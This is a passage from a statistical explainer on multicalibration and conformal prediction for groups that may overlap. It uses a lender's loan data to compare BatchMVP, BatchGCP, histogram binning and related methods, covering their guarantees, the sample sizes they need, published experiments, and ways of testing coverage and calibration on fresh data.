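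The number of rounds now follows. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, so the pinball loss does too. If some group's products add up to more than η, its worst cell has a product of at least η/(2m), and an exact patch lowers the overall loss by at least η/(4ρm). Rounding the new threshold to the grid can add back at most ρ/m². With m = 8ρ²/η, the net reduction is at least η²/(64ρ³), so the algorithm stops within 64ρ³/η² rounds. (Jung and colleagues print 32 instead of 64, but the two terms in their proof combine to half the reduction they state.)

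This limit is far too large to be useful. If we measure the lender's errors in units of $5,000, ρ is about 10, and η = 0.0001 gives a limit of about six trillion rounds, while the example took one round.

### Adding noise to the scores

A lender whose scores bunch together can make the assumption true by adding random noise. Suppose that 15% of the scores in a cell are errors of exactly $800. A threshold just below $800 has 80% coverage and a threshold of $800 has 95%, so no threshold has 90%. The lender adds a random amount between $0 and $50 to each score, which spreads the bunched scores evenly from $800 to $850. If no other scores lie nearby, a threshold of about $833 now has 90% coverage.

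The lender must treat new borrowers in the same way. It draws a random amount for each one and subtracts it from $833, so the interval extends between $783 and $833 on either side of the prediction. An error of $800 falls inside the interval two-thirds of the time, which adds 10 percentage points to the 80%.

Uniform noise of width w keeps ρ at or below 1/w, whatever the original distribution. Halving w keeps the intervals closer to their original widths, but it doubles the bound on ρ and multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by eight.

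### How well the guarantee protects each cell

When BatchMVP stops, the products in each group add up to at most η. No product is negative, so each one is also at most η by itself. The coverage error in any cell is therefore at most

√η / √(the cell's share of all cases).

For η = 0.0001, the limit depends on the size of the cell as follows.

| Loans in the cell, out of 5,000 | Largest possible coverage error |
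|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 10 points |
| 5 | 32 points |

Rare combinations have almost no protection. Coverage could be 80% in a cell of 50 loans and still be within the algorithm's tolerance. A smaller η tightens the limit but also leads to more patches that correct chance errors.

The same formula, applied with the group's share, limits the error in a whole group. Coverage among all the self-employed must be within 3.2 percentage points of 90%, so the 92% in the example is allowed.

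These limits apply to the calibration loans. For new loans there is also a sampling error. The bound on this error grows with the number of patches, as it does when patching probabilities. With three groups and 1,000 grid values, each round has about three million possible patches.

### The experiments of Jung and colleagues

Jung and colleagues compared BatchMVP with three other methods: a single threshold, the largest threshold among a case's groups, and BatchGCP, their quantile regression with one constant per group. The target was 90% coverage throughout.

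The first test used synthetic data with ten binary and 90 continuous features. Each binary feature defined two groups, one for each value, so every case belonged to ten of the 20 groups. The noise in the outcome depended on the binary features, with the tenth adding ten times as much variance as the first. The researchers trained a linear model on 5,000 cases, calibrated on 15,000 and tested on 20,000, using a grid of 100 thresholds. They repeated this 50 times.

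The second test was to predict people's incomes from 2018 census data for the ten largest US states. The groups were the two sexes and the five race categories with the most data. Within each state, 60% of the data went to training, 20% to calibration and 20% to testing. The grid had 300 thresholds, and the results are again averages over 50 runs.

| Method | Coverage within groups | Size of prediction sets | Error at individual thresholds |
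|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Too low in some groups, too high in others | About the same in every group | Low in some groups, high in others |
| Largest group threshold | Too high in nearly all synthetic groups and some census groups | Generally much larger | High in nearly all synthetic groups, uneven in the census data |
| BatchGCP | Almost exact | Adapts to the group | Low, and nearly as low as BatchMVP's on synthetic data |
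| BatchMVP | Within about 1 point on synthetic data, almost exact on census data | Adapts to the group | Low, and lower than BatchGCP's on census data |

A single threshold fails on the synthetic data because of how the noise was built. If the baseline noise is small, the threshold covers about 87% of cases with the tenth feature and 93% of those without it.

BatchGCP had slightly better group coverage than BatchMVP in both tests. This is plausible because BatchGCP fits group coverage directly, while BatchMVP stops once its errors are within a tolerance, and its patches can disturb group coverage, as in the lender's example.

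BatchGCP nearly matched BatchMVP on threshold error in the synthetic task, which is more surprising because BatchGCP has no guarantee for individual thresholds. It probably did so well because each feature added its own fixed amount of variance. The right threshold for a combination of features is then close to a sum of separate contributions, which is the form that BatchGCP fits. The lender's young self-employed need a threshold well above such a sum, and BatchMVP is more useful in cases like theirs. On the census data, BatchMVP's threshold error was very low in every group.

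A third test drew whole numbers below 5,000 and used 15 groups: all the numbers, the multiples of two, the multiples of three and so on. The noise depended on how many groups a number belonged to. Both algorithms generally reached the target in every group, and BatchMVP's coverage varied less between runs. Both had quantile calibration errors of around 0.001, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 points.

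BatchMVP stopped after an average of 46 rounds on the synthetic regression task and 11 on the census data. The state averages for the census data ranged from 9.7 in Illinois to 13.2 in North Carolina. Both algorithms took a few seconds on tens of thousands of cases.

BatchGCP did less well in a later test. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness (2025)* applied it to two classification tasks based on census data, one about income and one about education, and coverage fell significantly short for three groups in both. Small groups are one possible explanation. Jung and colleagues had left out the four race categories with the least data, where the constants would have been hardest to estimate.

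### From calibrated moments to calibrated thresholds

The first method for intervals with this kind of guarantee came from *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation (2020)*, which calibrates a predicted mean together with a predicted variance or higher moment, rather than calibrating thresholds. Among people in a listed group who receive the same pair of predictions, the mean and variance of their outcomes must match those predictions. The two have to be calibrated together because the variance within a group depends on how its members' means differ.

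A version of Chebyshev's inequality turns these predictions into an interval. The chance that an outcome Y lies at least t from its mean μ is at most the k-th moment, the average of |Y − μ|^k, divided by t^k. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% using the variance (k = 2), the interval must extend √10, or about 3.16, standard deviations on either side of the mean.

These intervals are valid but usually too wide, because the inequality has to hold for every distribution with that variance. Normal errors need only 1.64 standard deviations for 90% coverage, and 3.16 standard deviations give them 99.8%. If errors for the self-employed have a standard deviation of $500, their intervals extend $1,580 on either side instead of $820. Using the fourth moment reduces this distance to 2.34 standard deviations for normal errors, which still gives 98% coverage.

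*Online Multivalid Learning (2021)* removed this excess by calibrating the coverage of the intervals themselves. Its method works in the online setting, where each outcome arrives before the next prediction. The guarantee holds however the outcomes arise, even if an opponent chooses them. The forecaster has to choose its intervals partly at random.

That algorithm was mainly of theoretical interest. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction (2022)* introduced a practical version called MVP, which works with any non-conformity score. In a simulation with 20 groups, MVP reached the target coverage in every group, while a single threshold gave too much coverage in the low-noise group and too little in the high-noise group. The largest-threshold rule gave too much coverage in every group except the high-noise one. MVP's intervals were also narrower, but this may be partly because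 the other two methods had to set aside half their data for calibration.

A lender can't easily use a sequential method, because the lender learns what a borrower repaid only a year later, after approving many other loans. One way to adapt the method is to run it through the 5,000 calibration loans, save its state after each one, and pick a saved state at random for each new applicant. Jung and colleagues consider this generally impractical. BatchMVP instead produces a single fixed threshold function.

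When outcomes do arrive quickly, MVP still performs well. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization (2026)* tested it on 50,000 image classifications with a coverage target of 85%. When the images were drawn independently, MVP came close to the target and had the smallest prediction sets of any method. However, it could check every threshold against the true label after each image, while the other methods received less feedback. The test measured overall coverage, not coverage within groups.

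### Generated biographies

A language model's answer can contain many claims, some true and some false. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, asked two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, for biographies of 8,541 public figures. They sorted these people into 77 overlapping groups, defined by personal attributes, such as sex, and by pairs of attributes. An automated check labelled each claim true or false.

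They first calibrated the confidence in each claim. One of their initial scores was the share of repeated biographies that contained the same claim. For Llama with this score, the table shows the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, computed as the square root of the average squared gap.

| Correction | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 points | 65 points |
| Histogram binning | 9.4 points | 28 points |
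| Patching by group and predicted value | 1.9 points | 12 points |
| Platt scaling | 1.5 points | 24 points |
| Platt scaling with a term for each group | 1.2 points | 7.9 points |

Overall calibration gave little indication of how bad the worst group was. Platt scaling left a typical gap of 1.5 points over all claims but 24 points in one group. Using the groups also reduced the average squared error over all claims, from 0.169 with binning to 0.148 with patching, and from 0.152 with Platt scaling without the groups to 0.143 with them.

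Patching had done worse than histogram binning in question-answering tests by Detommaso and colleagues, who attributed this to overfitting. Liu and Wu stopped patching when it no longer helped on the calibration set, and they had several claims per biography to learn from, so their estimates were probably more reliable.

They then used conformal prediction to remove doubtful claims, so that all the claims left in a biography are true with a chosen probability. A biography's score is the highest confidence given to any of its false claims. A threshold above that score removes every false claim, along with any true ones that fall below it. If 90% of calibration biographies have scores below 0.8, keeping only claims with a confidence above 0.8 leaves about 90% of new biographies free of false claims.

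A single threshold achieved almost exactly the target coverage over all biographies, for targets from 50% to 90%. But the average coverage error across groups reached 10 points in some settings. Methods that used the groups reduced this error for both models and all three initial scores, although the improvement was smaller than for individual claims. Liu and Wu suggest that the smaller calibration set may be partly responsible, since each biography provides many claims but only one conformal score.

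They call these methods multivalid, but use the word in a weaker sense than Jung and colleagues do. Their patching algorithm finds the group with the worst coverage and gives all its members a new threshold. It doesn't check coverage at each threshold, so, like BatchGCP, it aims only for coverage within each group.

### A benchmark from 2026

*SimplexUQ* (You, Shi and Ou, 2026) compares BatchMVP to using a single threshold and to using separate thresholds for non-overlapping cells. The predictions in its 12 tasks are lists of shares that add up to 100%, such as the mix of cell types in a blood sample. For each method, the paper measures the largest difference between actual coverage and the 90% target across several overlapping groups. The table shows this difference averaged over the six tasks with real predictors.

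| Task | Single threshold | Separate thresholds | BatchMVP | Overall coverage of BatchMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in images (CIFAR-10) | 36.2 points | 4.7 points | 9.9 points | 95.3% |
| Topics of newsgroup posts | 4.8 points | 4.7 points | 3.9 points | 89.7% |
| Emotions in headlines | 12.8 points | 9.0 points | 10.1 points | 88.9% |
| Materials in aerial images (Samson) | 24.8 points | 6.2 points | 9.7 points | 96.2% |
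| Cell types in blood | 14.9 points | 8.5 points | 5.3 points | 90.0% |
| Age from photographs | 28.5 points | 9.0 points | 8.0 points | 91.9% |

BatchMVP was better than a single threshold on 11 of the 12 tasks. The exception was a synthetic task where all cases had similar errors, so there was nothing to correct. Separate thresholds were better than BatchMVP on seven tasks, even though they accounted for only one way of dividing the cases. They were better on all 12 when measured on that division alone.

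BatchMVP may over-cover on CIFAR-10 because the scores are bunched together. The classifier is almost certain about many images, so their scores are probably very close to zero. You et al. used a grid of 1,000 thresholds, and even the lowest may cover nearly all of these images. In that case, the algorithm has no lower threshold to move them to. You et al. list the coarseness of the grid among several features of their version that could affect the results.

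The benchmark didn't include BatchGCP. It measured coverage only within groups, so it provides no evidence about coverage at individual thresholds, which is the main reason to choose BatchMVP over a single quantile regression.

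## Comparing the guarantees and the data they need

In the table, d is the number of groups, w is a group's share of the population, and m is the number of calibration cases in a cell. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Guarantee | Bins or groups | Average or calibration set | Assumptions | How the error falls with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | Every prediction is within ε of its bin's true average | B bins of the score | Calibration set | Independent draws, bins chosen without the labels | √(B/n) |
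| Batch multicalibration | Predictions are calibrated in each group at each predicted value, with larger errors allowed in rare cells | Listed groups, which may overlap | Calibration set | Independent draws | n^(−1/3) at best, or n^(−1/2) for a fixed number of groups |
| Split conformal | Coverage of at least 1 − α | Everyone | Average, or calibration set with a small allowance | Exchangeable cases, or independent draws for the calibration set | 1/n on average, 1/√n for the calibration set |
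| Per-cell conformal | Coverage of at least 1 − α in each cell | Cells that don't overlap | As for split conformal | As for split conformal | 1/m on average, 1/√m for the calibration set |
| BatchGCP | Coverage close to 1 − α in each group | Listed groups, which may overlap | Calibration set | Independent draws, and distinct scores to limit excess coverage | √(d/(wn)) |
| Conditional conformal | Coverage of at least 1 − α in each group | Listed groups, which may overlap | Average | Exchangeable cases, and continuous scores to limit excess coverage | d/(wn) |
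| BatchMVP | Coverage close to 1 − α in each group at each threshold, with larger errors allowed in rare cells | Listed groups, which may overlap | Calibration set | Independent draws, scores that don't bunch together | 1/√n for the squared error, if the number of rounds is fixed |

The errors in the last column are of different kinds, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, conditional conformal prediction (the quantile regression that includes the new case) seems to converge much faster than BatchGCP, but its rate is for an average over many calibration sets.

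The two assumptions about how the data arise are closely related. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it can be generated by picking one distribution at random and then drawing every case independently from it. Jung and colleagues point out that their calibration-set guarantees therefore carry over to such sequences. For example, if the state of the economy is random but stays the same for all the lender's loans, past and future, the loans are exchangeable without being independent, and the guarantees still hold.

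### How many cases multicalibration needs

Multicalibration dates from 2017, but nobody knew how many cases it requires until *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* settled the question in April 2026, up to logarithmic factors. The paper measures the error in a group G by

the sum over predicted values v of P(X ∈ G, f(X) = v) × |E[Y | X ∈ G, f(X) = v] − v|,

and takes the largest error over all groups. This is the ECE within the group, multiplied by the group's share of the population. An error of 0.01 therefore allows an average gap of 1 percentage point over all borrowers, but 10 points among the self-employed, who are a tenth of them.

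Plain calibration is easy by this measure. The lender can predict the overall default rate for everyone, and estimating that rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases. The exponent is the same for a fixed list of groups. With k groups there are at most 2^k combinations of memberships, and the lender can predict the average outcome in each, which takes about 2^k/ε² cases. This predictor meets the requirement even though it ignores the model's score and everything on the application except group membership.

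If the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks, about 1/ε³ cases are both necessary and sufficient. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 then takes a million cases instead of 10,000, and halving the error takes eight times as many cases instead of four. By the same rough count, at an error of 0.01, predicting an average for each combination of groups needs fewer cases for up to six groups, since seven groups give 128 combinations, which is more than 1/ε = 100.

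The number of groups has little effect on the data requirement beyond that point. The upper bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, and the lower bound already holds when that number is a power of log(1/ε). How the requirement depends on both ε and the number of groups when there are fewer groups is still an open question.

### A population that is hard to calibrate

The lower bound comes from an artificial population with R equally common kinds of applicant, where R is roughly 1/ε. Their default rates rise in steps from the first kind to the last. Many such sets of rates are possible, differing by shifts of about 1/R in the individual rates, and the lender doesn't know which set is the true one.

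Ordinary calibration allows errors to cancel. A lender that predicts the average default rate for everyone is calibrated, but it overstates the risk for the kinds of borrower with the lowest rates and understates it for those with the highest. Because the rates rise along the order, any prediction v overstates the risk for the kinds below some point and understates it for those above. Although the list contains few groups, combinations of them can approximate every such split. Calibration within the groups therefore rules out the cancellation, so the predictions must be close to the true default rates.

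A predictor this accurate also identifies the true staircase, since the other candidates are all too far from its predictions. But that takes a lot of data. Distinguishing two default rates that differ by 1/R takes about R² loans, just as it takes many tosses to distinguish two slightly different coins. With R kinds of applicant, the total is about R³. If R = 100, the lender needs about 10,000 loans of each kind, or a million in all. (The formal proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can pick the true distribution out of many.)

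### Earlier bounds, and the cost of randomness

When its error is converted to the same measure, the original 2017 algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ cases. Algorithms from 2022 and 2023 reduced this to 1/ε⁴, and one from 2025 leads to 1/ε³. At ε = 0.01, these formulas give 100 trillion, 100 million and one million cases. The best earlier lower bound was 1/ε^2.5, but it applied only to deterministic predictors, so it was still possible that randomised ones needed only 1/ε². The 2026 lower bound applies to both deterministic and randomised predictors.

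The only methods known to reach the 1/ε³ rate produce randomised predictors. The 2025 algorithm goes through the calibration cases one at a time, and at each step it has a rule that gives every possible applicant a probability distribution over a grid of predicted values. The final predictor averages all these rules. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but increases the sampling error, and the two balance at about n^(1/3) values, or about 17 for 5,000 loans.

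The predictor then draws each applicant's default risk at random from the averaged distribution, so two identical applications can get different predictions. A lender may find that hard to defend. Among the deterministic methods in the paper's comparison, the 2017 algorithm still has the best rate.

Lu and colleagues extended the result in August 2026 to properties that have to be calibrated together, as a variance does with its mean. For k linked properties, where k is at least 2, about 1/ε^(k+2) cases are necessary and sufficient. They work out three examples:

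- The mean and the mean absolute deviation take 1/ε⁴ cases.
- A quantile and the conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome beyond that quantile, also take 1/ε⁴.
- The mean, variance and skewness take 1/ε⁵.

In their hard population, the kinds of applicant form a k-dimensional grid with R^k points, and each point again needs about R² loans. At ε = 0.01, calibrating two linked properties takes about 100 million loans, and calibrating three takes about 10 billion. A lender that wants calibrated forecasts of the average and spread of repayments in many groups therefore has to accept a much larger error or calibrate in far fewer groups.

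### Coverage in overlapping groups: from the fourth root to the square root

In the first calibration-set guarantee for BatchGCP, the error shrinks like n^(−1/4), so reducing it from 10 points to 1 takes 10,000 times as many cases.

The fourth root comes from Jung and colleagues' proof of the guarantee. They show that the pinball loss of the fitted constants is within about 1/√n of the smallest possible loss. If coverage is off by Δ in a group that makes up a share w of the population, the loss is at least wΔ²/(2ρ) above the minimum, where ρ limits how fast coverage can rise with the threshold. So Δ² is at most of order 1/√n, and Δ is at most of order n^(−1/4).

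Duchi gets a better rate by working with coverage directly. The first-order condition of the regression already makes coverage on the calibration set almost exact in every group. The proof then has to show that calibration coverage is close to population coverage for every threshold function the regression could have produced. With d constants, these functions have a VC dimension of d, which limits the largest difference between the two coverages to about √(d log n / n). Reducing the error from 10 points to 1 therefore takes only about 100 times as many cases, ignoring the logarithm.

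The parameter ρ doesn't appear in this argument, and even the limit on excess coverage requires only that no two scores are equal.

In its sharper form, the theorem limits the miss rate in a group with share w to about

α + c × [ √(α d log n / (wn)) + d log n / (wn) ],

where c is a constant that the proof doesn't specify. The factor α under the root reflects the fact that a miss rate near zero varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. For the self-employed, with δ = 0.1 and the exact confidence terms included, the error would be about 14 percentage points if c were 1. A weaker version has explicit constants, but it allows a shortfall of 31 points over all borrowers and is useless for the self-employed. The theorem therefore shows how fast the error shrinks without giving the lender a usable margin.

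For a single threshold, Duchi's refinement has usable constants. With 5,000 loans, it guarantees at least 88.9% coverage with 95% confidence, compared with 88.3% from the simpler bound and 89.3% from the Beta distribution.

BatchGCP has the best possible rate for a method of its kind, apart from a logarithmic factor. Duchi cites a theorem by Areces and colleagues that applies to all methods that include a label if its score is below an estimated threshold, or between two estimated limits. For any class of weightings that give each case a weight of +1 or −1, if the class has VC dimension d, there is a population in which the weighted coverage error is at least a constant times √(dα(1 − α)/n) with a fixed probability, however large n is.

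An example with ten separate groups of 500 loans each shows why. Coverage in each group has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If we give a weight of +1 to groups with too much coverage and −1 to those with too little, the errors add up instead of cancelling and average about 1.1 points. The formula without its constant gives 1.3 points.

### An average can converge faster

Conditional conformal prediction limits excess coverage among the self-employed to 0.6 points, but only on average over calibration sets. If one lender's intervals cover 88% of the self-employed and another's cover 92.6%, the average of 90.3% is within the bound, although neither lender has that coverage.

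Split conformal prediction has both rates too. With 5,000 loans, its average coverage is within 0.02 points of the target, while coverage for a single calibration set has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Gibbs and colleagues say their guarantee and BatchGCP's are not directly comparable, because theirs converges faster but BatchGCP's is of a stronger kind. In their simulations, their method's coverage stayed close to the target from one calibration set to the next, but they don't prove that it must.

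Conditional conformal prediction is a form of full conformal prediction, which refits a model for every candidate label. Bian and Barber (2023) proved in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that full conformal prediction has no calibration-set guarantee without assumptions about the data or the fitting algorithm. For any distribution with continuous features, they construct a fitting algorithm for which the guarantee fails.

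Their construction works like a clock with many equal segments. Each case's features determine how many segments it moves the hand, and every number of segments is equally likely. To predict the outcome of one case, the algorithm adds up the moves of all n + 1 cases and then undoes that case's own move. If the hand is now in the first tenth of the clock (slightly less in the proof), the prediction is very large, and otherwise it is zero.

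For a new borrower, undoing their own move returns the hand to the position determined by the other n cases, which is the same for every new borrower. In about a tenth of data sets, that position is in the first tenth of the clock, and the model makes an absurd prediction for every new borrower. For the n original cases, undoing their moves leads to positions all around the clock, so about 90% of them get a prediction of zero and have ordinary errors. The threshold is therefore ordinary, and intervals of that width around the absurd predictions miss the outcomes of almost all new borrowers.

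By the theorem, at least 7.8% of data sets with a million cases lead to coverage of no more than one in a trillion. Split conformal prediction avoids this because the model is fixed before the calibration cases arrive. The errors on those cases are therefore independent of one another, and the threshold settles near its true value. In full conformal prediction, every error depends on all the cases.

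The algorithm in this construction is very different from a quantile regression with three constants, so there is little reason to expect conditional conformal prediction to fail in the same way. But proving a calibration-set guarantee for conditional conformal prediction would require using the properties of quantile regression.

Bian and Barber also studied CV+, which trains the model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and computes errors on the part left out. CV+ has a calibration-set guarantee, but only for a miss rate of about 2α. With 5,000 loans split into ten parts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage is 66%, although typical coverage is close to 90%.

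### What the theorems require and what the experiments used

Jung and colleagues prove that BatchMVP stops within 8ρ³/η² rounds with high probability if the number of calibration cases is at least

92,928 × [ ln(128ρ³/(η²δ)) + (8ρ³/η²) × ln(ρ⁴d/η²) ] × ρ⁶/η⁴,

for scores between 0 and 1. The Lipschitz constant ρ cannot be less than 1 on this scale. It equals 1 only if everyone's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and then no group needs a correction at all. Even in this most favourable case, with η = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and three groups, the theorem requires 7.7 × 10¹⁸ cases. With the 20 groups of their synthetic experiment, it requires 9.1 × 10¹⁸. The experiment used 15,000, and BatchMVP stopped after 46 rounds on average, with coverage within about a point of the target in every group.

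We can trace the size of this number through the proof:

- The limit on the number of rounds is 80,000. Since the pinball loss lies between 0 and 1, the proof can count on an improvement of only 1/80,000 per round.
- Detecting such a small improvement reliably takes a multiple of 80,000² cases, or 6.4 billion.
- The estimates must be accurate for every sequence of patches that the algorithm could make in 80,000 rounds, which multiplies the requirement by about 825,000.
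- Constants multiply it by another 1,450.

A second theorem uses the number of rounds the algorithm actually took. With 46 rounds, 20 groups and the same settings, about 380 billion cases are enough to keep the true error below twice the tolerance. This is a great improvement but still far from practical. One reason is that the proof allows the sampling error in a squared gap to be four times the sampling error in coverage. For a gap of around 10 points, it is closer to a fifth of the sampling error in coverage. The proof therefore allows for an error about 20 times too large, which multiplies the number of cases by about 400.

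The task needs much less data than these theorems suggest. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* also covers quantiles, provided the scores have a bounded density. It shows that about η^(−3/2) cases are necessary and sufficient for a measure of squared error very similar to BatchMVP's. At η = 0.01 that is 1,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem for BatchMVP requires a number of cases that grows like η^(−6). The method that achieves the lower rate is again randomised.

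The explicit bound for BatchGCP is similarly loose. With ρ = 1, three groups and δ = 0.1, it takes about 320 billion loans to guarantee a coverage error of at most 5 points among the self-employed.

The experiments are better evidence of how these two algorithms behave at realistic sample sizes, but only for data like those in the experiments.

### Binning within a group of 500

The bound for histogram binning, 7.3 percentage points with ten bins and all 5,000 loans, is loose too, but a lender can use it. If the lender bins the 500 self-employed borrowers separately, each bin has at least 49 labels, and the error bound is

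√( log(2 × 10/0.1) / (2 × 49) ) = √(5.30/98) ≈ 0.23.

The true default rate for a prediction of 10% might then be 33%. The error is about √10 times as large because each bin has about a tenth as many labels. To reduce the error to 7.3 points with ten bins, the lender would need 5,000 loans to self-employed borrowers, or about 50,000 loans in total.

Using fewer bins lowers the bound more. For the self-employed, the bound is 8.6 points with two bins and 5.5 with one. For the 100 self-employed borrowers under 30, it is 12.3 points even with one bin, and 54 with ten.

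The same 500 loans give a tighter guarantee for prediction sets. A separate threshold for the self-employed has coverage of at least 87.7% with 95% confidence, 2.3 points below the target. This is partly because the lender estimates one threshold instead of ten default rates. The exact distribution of coverage is also known, whereas the binning bound must hold even for default rates near 50%.

### Choosing a method

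A lender that wants a probability of default for each applicant and has no particular groups in mind can use histogram binning with about ten bins. If the lender assumes that risk changes smoothly with the score, Platt scaling will probably predict better.

To calibrate default risks within a few groups that don't overlap, the lender can bin each group separately, with one or two bins per group. Batch multicalibration handles overlapping groups, but its benefits are clearest with hundreds of thousands of cases or when the original model is badly calibrated. With 5,000 loans, the lender should list only a few large groups, set η well above the level that chance produces, and expect only a few patches.

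Split conformal prediction suits repayment intervals if overall coverage is enough. When groups matter, the lender should first check whether it can divide the loans into cells, one for each combination of groups. Its three groups make only four cells, and the smallest has 100 loans, so it can compute a separate threshold for each. If it uses the 97th smallest score in the smallest cell and raises the other thresholds in the same way, all four cells have at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. No other method for overlapping groups offers such a strong guarantee with so little data. The drawback is that coverage is higher than necessary, averaging 96% in the smallest cell.

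Crossing stops working when many cells have fewer than about 100 cases. Conditional conformal prediction then suits a lender that recalibrates often, because a guarantee that holds on average describes the lender's long-run results. It is also the safer choice when the number of groups is more than a few percent of the number of cases. When the number of groups is below 1% of the number of cases, BatchGCP needs one regression, and the approximation for normally distributed features puts its expected shortfall in overall coverage at only about 0.4 percentage points. If the groups depend on the outcome, as with borrowers who default, the lender can use per-cell thresholds or, where groups overlap, the Kandinsky version of the regression.

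BatchMVP is worth trying when the lender suspects errors are concentrated in combinations it hasn't listed, like the young self-employed with their $900 threshold. The method needs finely graded scores and preferably tens of thousands of cases. For a handful of known combinations, adding them to the list and using BatchGCP is simpler.

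## Checking bins and groups on fresh data

Whichever method a lender chooses, it can check the result on labelled loans that were not used in training or calibration. Suppose it has a test set of another 5,000 such loans, with the same mix of borrowers as before. For each loan, it records whether the interval contained the actual repayment. The measured coverage, overall or within a group, is the share of loans whose intervals did.

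### How many test cases a group needs

If true coverage is 90%, measured coverage has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/t), where t is the number of test cases. The table also uses exact binomial probabilities to show how low measured coverage has to be before the lender can reject 90% at the 5% level. The last column applies to a lender that tests 20 groups at once.

| Test cases in the group | Standard error | Suspicious if only this group is tested | Suspicious if it is one of 20 groups |
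|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84.0% or less | 80.0% or less |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 87.6% or less | 85.8% or less |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 89.3% or less | 88.8% or less |

A test on a small group can easily miss a real shortfall in coverage. For an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, the lender needs about 70 test cases from the group if true coverage is 80%, 250 if it is 85% and 1,500 if it is 88%. The young self-employed are 2% of borrowers, so the lender needs about 12,500 test loans to find 250 of them.

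A confidence interval for a group's coverage is more informative than a pass or fail result. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed from exact binomial probabilities, is a standard choice. If the prediction intervals cover the outcomes of 435 of 500 self-employed borrowers, or 87%, the 95% confidence interval for the group's true coverage runs from 83.7% to 89.8%.

These figures describe the one set of thresholds that the lender computed. A programmer checking whether the code is correct should expect more variation. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that the finite calibration set determines the true coverage, and the finite test set adds noise to its measurement. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a formula for the combined spread. With 100 calibration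 cases and 100 test cases, the standard deviation is 4.2 points, so a measured coverage of 86% does not by itself indicate a bug.

### Testing many groups at once

Suppose the lender tests 20 groups that don't overlap, each at the 5% level, and all have a true coverage of 90%. On average, one group will fail the test, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 500 test cases per group, the lowest measured coverage among the 20 will be about 87.5%. A published figure for "worst-group coverage" is therefore likely to be below target even when every group's true coverage is on target.

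The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, so each test uses a level of 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the groups overlap. The Holm correction keeps this guarantee and can detect more. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the group is sound.)

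A lender that can tolerate a few false alarms can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of sound groups among those flagged. It finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most j × 5%/20, and flags the j groups with the smallest p-values. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007 and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni and Holm flag one group and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three. This limit on false alarms is guaranteed when the tests are independent and under some kinds of dependence.

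Any correction for multiple testing relies on accurate p-values. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applied Benjamini–Hochberg to each of four tests in simulations where 1,000 cases fell into 26 groups, about 38 per group. Two of the tests, both approximate, flagged sound groups far too often. The lender can avoid this problem by using exact binomial p-values, because coverage is calculated from a count of hits.

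The lender also has to choose its groups before it sees the results. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, likens choosing them afterwards to p-hacking, because the correction for multiple tests then covers only the tests that the analyst reports.

Counting the groups that fall below target can also mislead, because a group whose true coverage meets its target will still have a measured coverage below it nearly half the time. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that one form of conformal prediction under-covered 44% of high-risk subgroups in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Such a count means little without the sizes of the shortfalls and of the groups.

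The Bonferroni correction gives wider margins than necessary when hundreds of groups overlap, because their errors are correlated. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, estimate this dependence with the bootstrap. They resample the test set many times with replacement, record the largest suitably scaled error across groups each time, and use a high quantile of these maxima to set the margin for every group.

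One experiment checked the coverage of 90% prediction sets on simulated data with one feature between 0 and 5, using 4,000 held-out cases and 1,275 overlapping ranges of the feature. With 95% confidence, coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2. The confidence level is exact only in the limit of large samples.

### Two opposite biases in measured ECE

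Calibration is harder to test than coverage because the lender has to estimate the true default rate for each prediction. The usual way to estimate ECE is to sort the test cases into bins, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed default rate in each bin, and average the absolute gaps.

For predictions from histogram binning, this estimate is too high on average. In a bin of 500 test loans with a true default rate of 6%, chance alone moves the observed rate by an average of 0.8 points. A perfectly calibrated model with ten such bins would therefore have a measured ECE of about 0.8 points on 5,000 test loans, and 2.6 points on 500. The bias is largest for well-calibrated models, because when the real gap is zero, every chance error counts as miscalibration. When the real gap is 5 points, errors of a point in either direction cancel out.

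Gupta and Ramdas argue that noise is unlikely to favour one method over another, so comparisons between methods remain reliable. Comparisons are safest when the methods produce the same number of distinct predictions, since 50 bins contribute more noise than 10.

Binning a continuous score can also make its calibration error look smaller than it is. Suppose half the borrowers in a bin have a predicted risk of 10.5% and a true risk of 14.5%, while the other half have a predicted risk of 11.5% and a true risk of 7.5%. The average predicted risk and the average true risk are both 11%, so the bin appears perfectly calibrated, although every prediction is off by 4 points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that the binned error never exceeds the true error, and that for any choice of bins there is a population where the binned error is zero and the true error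 is at least 49 points.

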